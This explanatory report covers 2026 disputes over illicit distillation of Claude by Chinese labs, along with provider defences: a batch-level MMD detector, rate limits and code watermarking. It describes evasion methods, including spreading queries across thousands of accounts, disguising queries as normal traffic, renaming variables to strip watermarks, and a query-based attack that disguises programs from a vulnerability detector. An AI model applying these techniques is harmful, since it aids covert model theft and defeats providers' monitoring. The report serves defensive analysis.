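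The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is especially disputed. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Later the same day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The advisory repeats Kratsios's claim. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic mentions its Opus models but not Fable 5.

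Even if a company trained on Claude's answers, it is unclear how much of its model's ability came from them. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation greatly improved coding and agent skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Only a model's developer could measure the effect on that model, by retraining it without the disputed data.

The accused companies said little at first. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when it published. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment by 25 June. The article also quotes a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later,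 as calling distillation a widely adopted technique.

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory by calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

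### Ordinary practice or theft

Both sides agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Developers routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. The dispute is about whose model supplies the answers and how the other company gets them.

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization, and says that fraud usually makes it possible. It says the laboratories reached Claude through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or access keys. Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, but these statements don't establish whether breaking a provider's terms of service is legally theft.

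Many cases are less clear. A researcher might pay for an account, collect 10,000 answers and train a small translator on them. The method is the same as in the large campaigns, but it involves no fraud and little commercial harm. Li and colleagues did roughly this with OpenAI's model. They published their collection scripts but withheld the data to prevent misuse.

### Watching the queries

A single query rarely reveals an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

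Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test queries in batches of 1,500. They convert each query to an embedding and compare the batch with earlier, normal traffic by

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y),$$

where $X$ is the normal traffic, $Y$ is the new batch and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries. If the average is 0.5 within the normal traffic, within the new batch and between the two, the result is 0. If the new queries are more alike (0.7) and less like the normal ones (0.4), the result is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold set from normal traffic alone.

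The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth did. A service that handles 15 million queries a day would have 10,000 batches, so it would get about 30 false alarms.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by sending queries that resemble normal traffic more closely. Liu and colleagues tested this on a task that classifies film reviews. When these queries made up 5% of the batch, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 67.4%, and its agreement with the target fell from 78.3% to 70.1%.

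The detector also needs clean traffic for comparison. When attackers had sent 5% of the supposedly normal queries, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of normal batches. That is a serious problem for a provider that has been under attack for months. Liu and colleagues didn't test the detector on code queries. Coding agents send long, repetitive requests even in normal use, which could make an attacker harder to pick out.

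Per-account rate limits work only against large campaigns. In ten days, an account limited to 1,000 queries a day could collect the 10,000 answers that Li and colleagues used for translation. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take one account over 400 years, so a large campaign needs many accounts. But accounts are evidently easy to get. Anthropic describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers.

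An attacker who spreads queries across enough accounts can make each one look fairly normal. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A programmer running several coding agents could plausibly make that many, since every step an agent takes can count as an exchange. So Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization instead of banning them one at a time.

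The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. For code this could be dangerous, because a wrongly suspected customer might build the altered answer into a program. Anthropic has instead made the model summarize its reasoning, so that a stolen transcript is less useful for training. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how well this works.

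### Marking the answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It doesn't prevent copying, but it may help the provider recognize its own answers, or a model trained on them. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model favours tokens from the "green" half. To test a text of $T$ tokens, the provider counts the green ones, $g$, and computes

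$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

Unmarked text gives a $z$ near 0 and exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

Code is hard to watermark because the programming language often determines the next token. Suppose the model has a free choice for one token in five and always picks a green one, while the rest are green half the time. A program of 100 tokens then has 60 green tokens, and $z$ is only 2. A program needs 400 tokens, 240 of them green, to reach a $z$ of 4.

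Many of those free choices are names, which an attacker can change. If half of the free choices in the 400-token program are in names, replacing all the names at random leaves about 220 green tokens and lowers $z$ from 4 to 2. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) found that renaming variables and inserting dead code can erase watermarks from generated code. The attacker can do this automatically to every stolen answer before training on it.

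If the provider suspects that a whole model is a copy, it can collect as much of that model's output as it likes. Even a faint trace of the watermark could therefore be enough, provided that the copy has learned it. If 51% of 400,000 tokens are green, $z$ is about 12.6, although this calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they are not in repetitive code.

Some copying methods reduce that trace. Sun and colleagues describe LoRD, which uses the target's answers as a guide instead of training the copy to reproduce them word for word, and so resists watermarks better. They also describe ModelShield, which instructs the target to include certain words in its answers. In code, such words could mostly go only in names, comments and text strings, and names and comments are easy to replace or remove.

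### Many queries, limited accuracy?

Pan and colleagues rate model stealing as needing no inside information but requiring many costly queries and yielding a copy of limited accuracy. Almost none of their evidence came from code models, and the same is largely true of other surveys of the field. Sun and colleagues list 17 earlier stealing attacks, most of them on image classifiers and other small networks, and describe only the one by Li and colleagues as targeting code abilities.

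That attack worked even though Li and colleagues didn't know the target's design or training data and didn't use its confidence scores. But they needed realistic inputs, which are easy to find for common tasks but may not be for a company's private programming language.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much they want to copy. Copying a single skill took between 2,000 and 10,000 queries. STRIKE, the evasion attack that combines all three input changes, used an average of 1,505 queries to disguise one program from a vulnerability detector, so stealing a narrow skill can take about as many queries as evading a detector a few times. The alleged campaigns to copy the broad abilities of a leading model ran to tens of millions of exchanges, though even that may cost little compared with developing those abilities independently.

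The small copies scored close to or above the target on similarity to reference answers, but nobody ran the code they generated. The target was also a 2022 model that the best current models far surpass. The evasion attack's low success rate is better evidence of a limit, because it suggests that a copy can perform about as well as the original and still make quite different mistakes.
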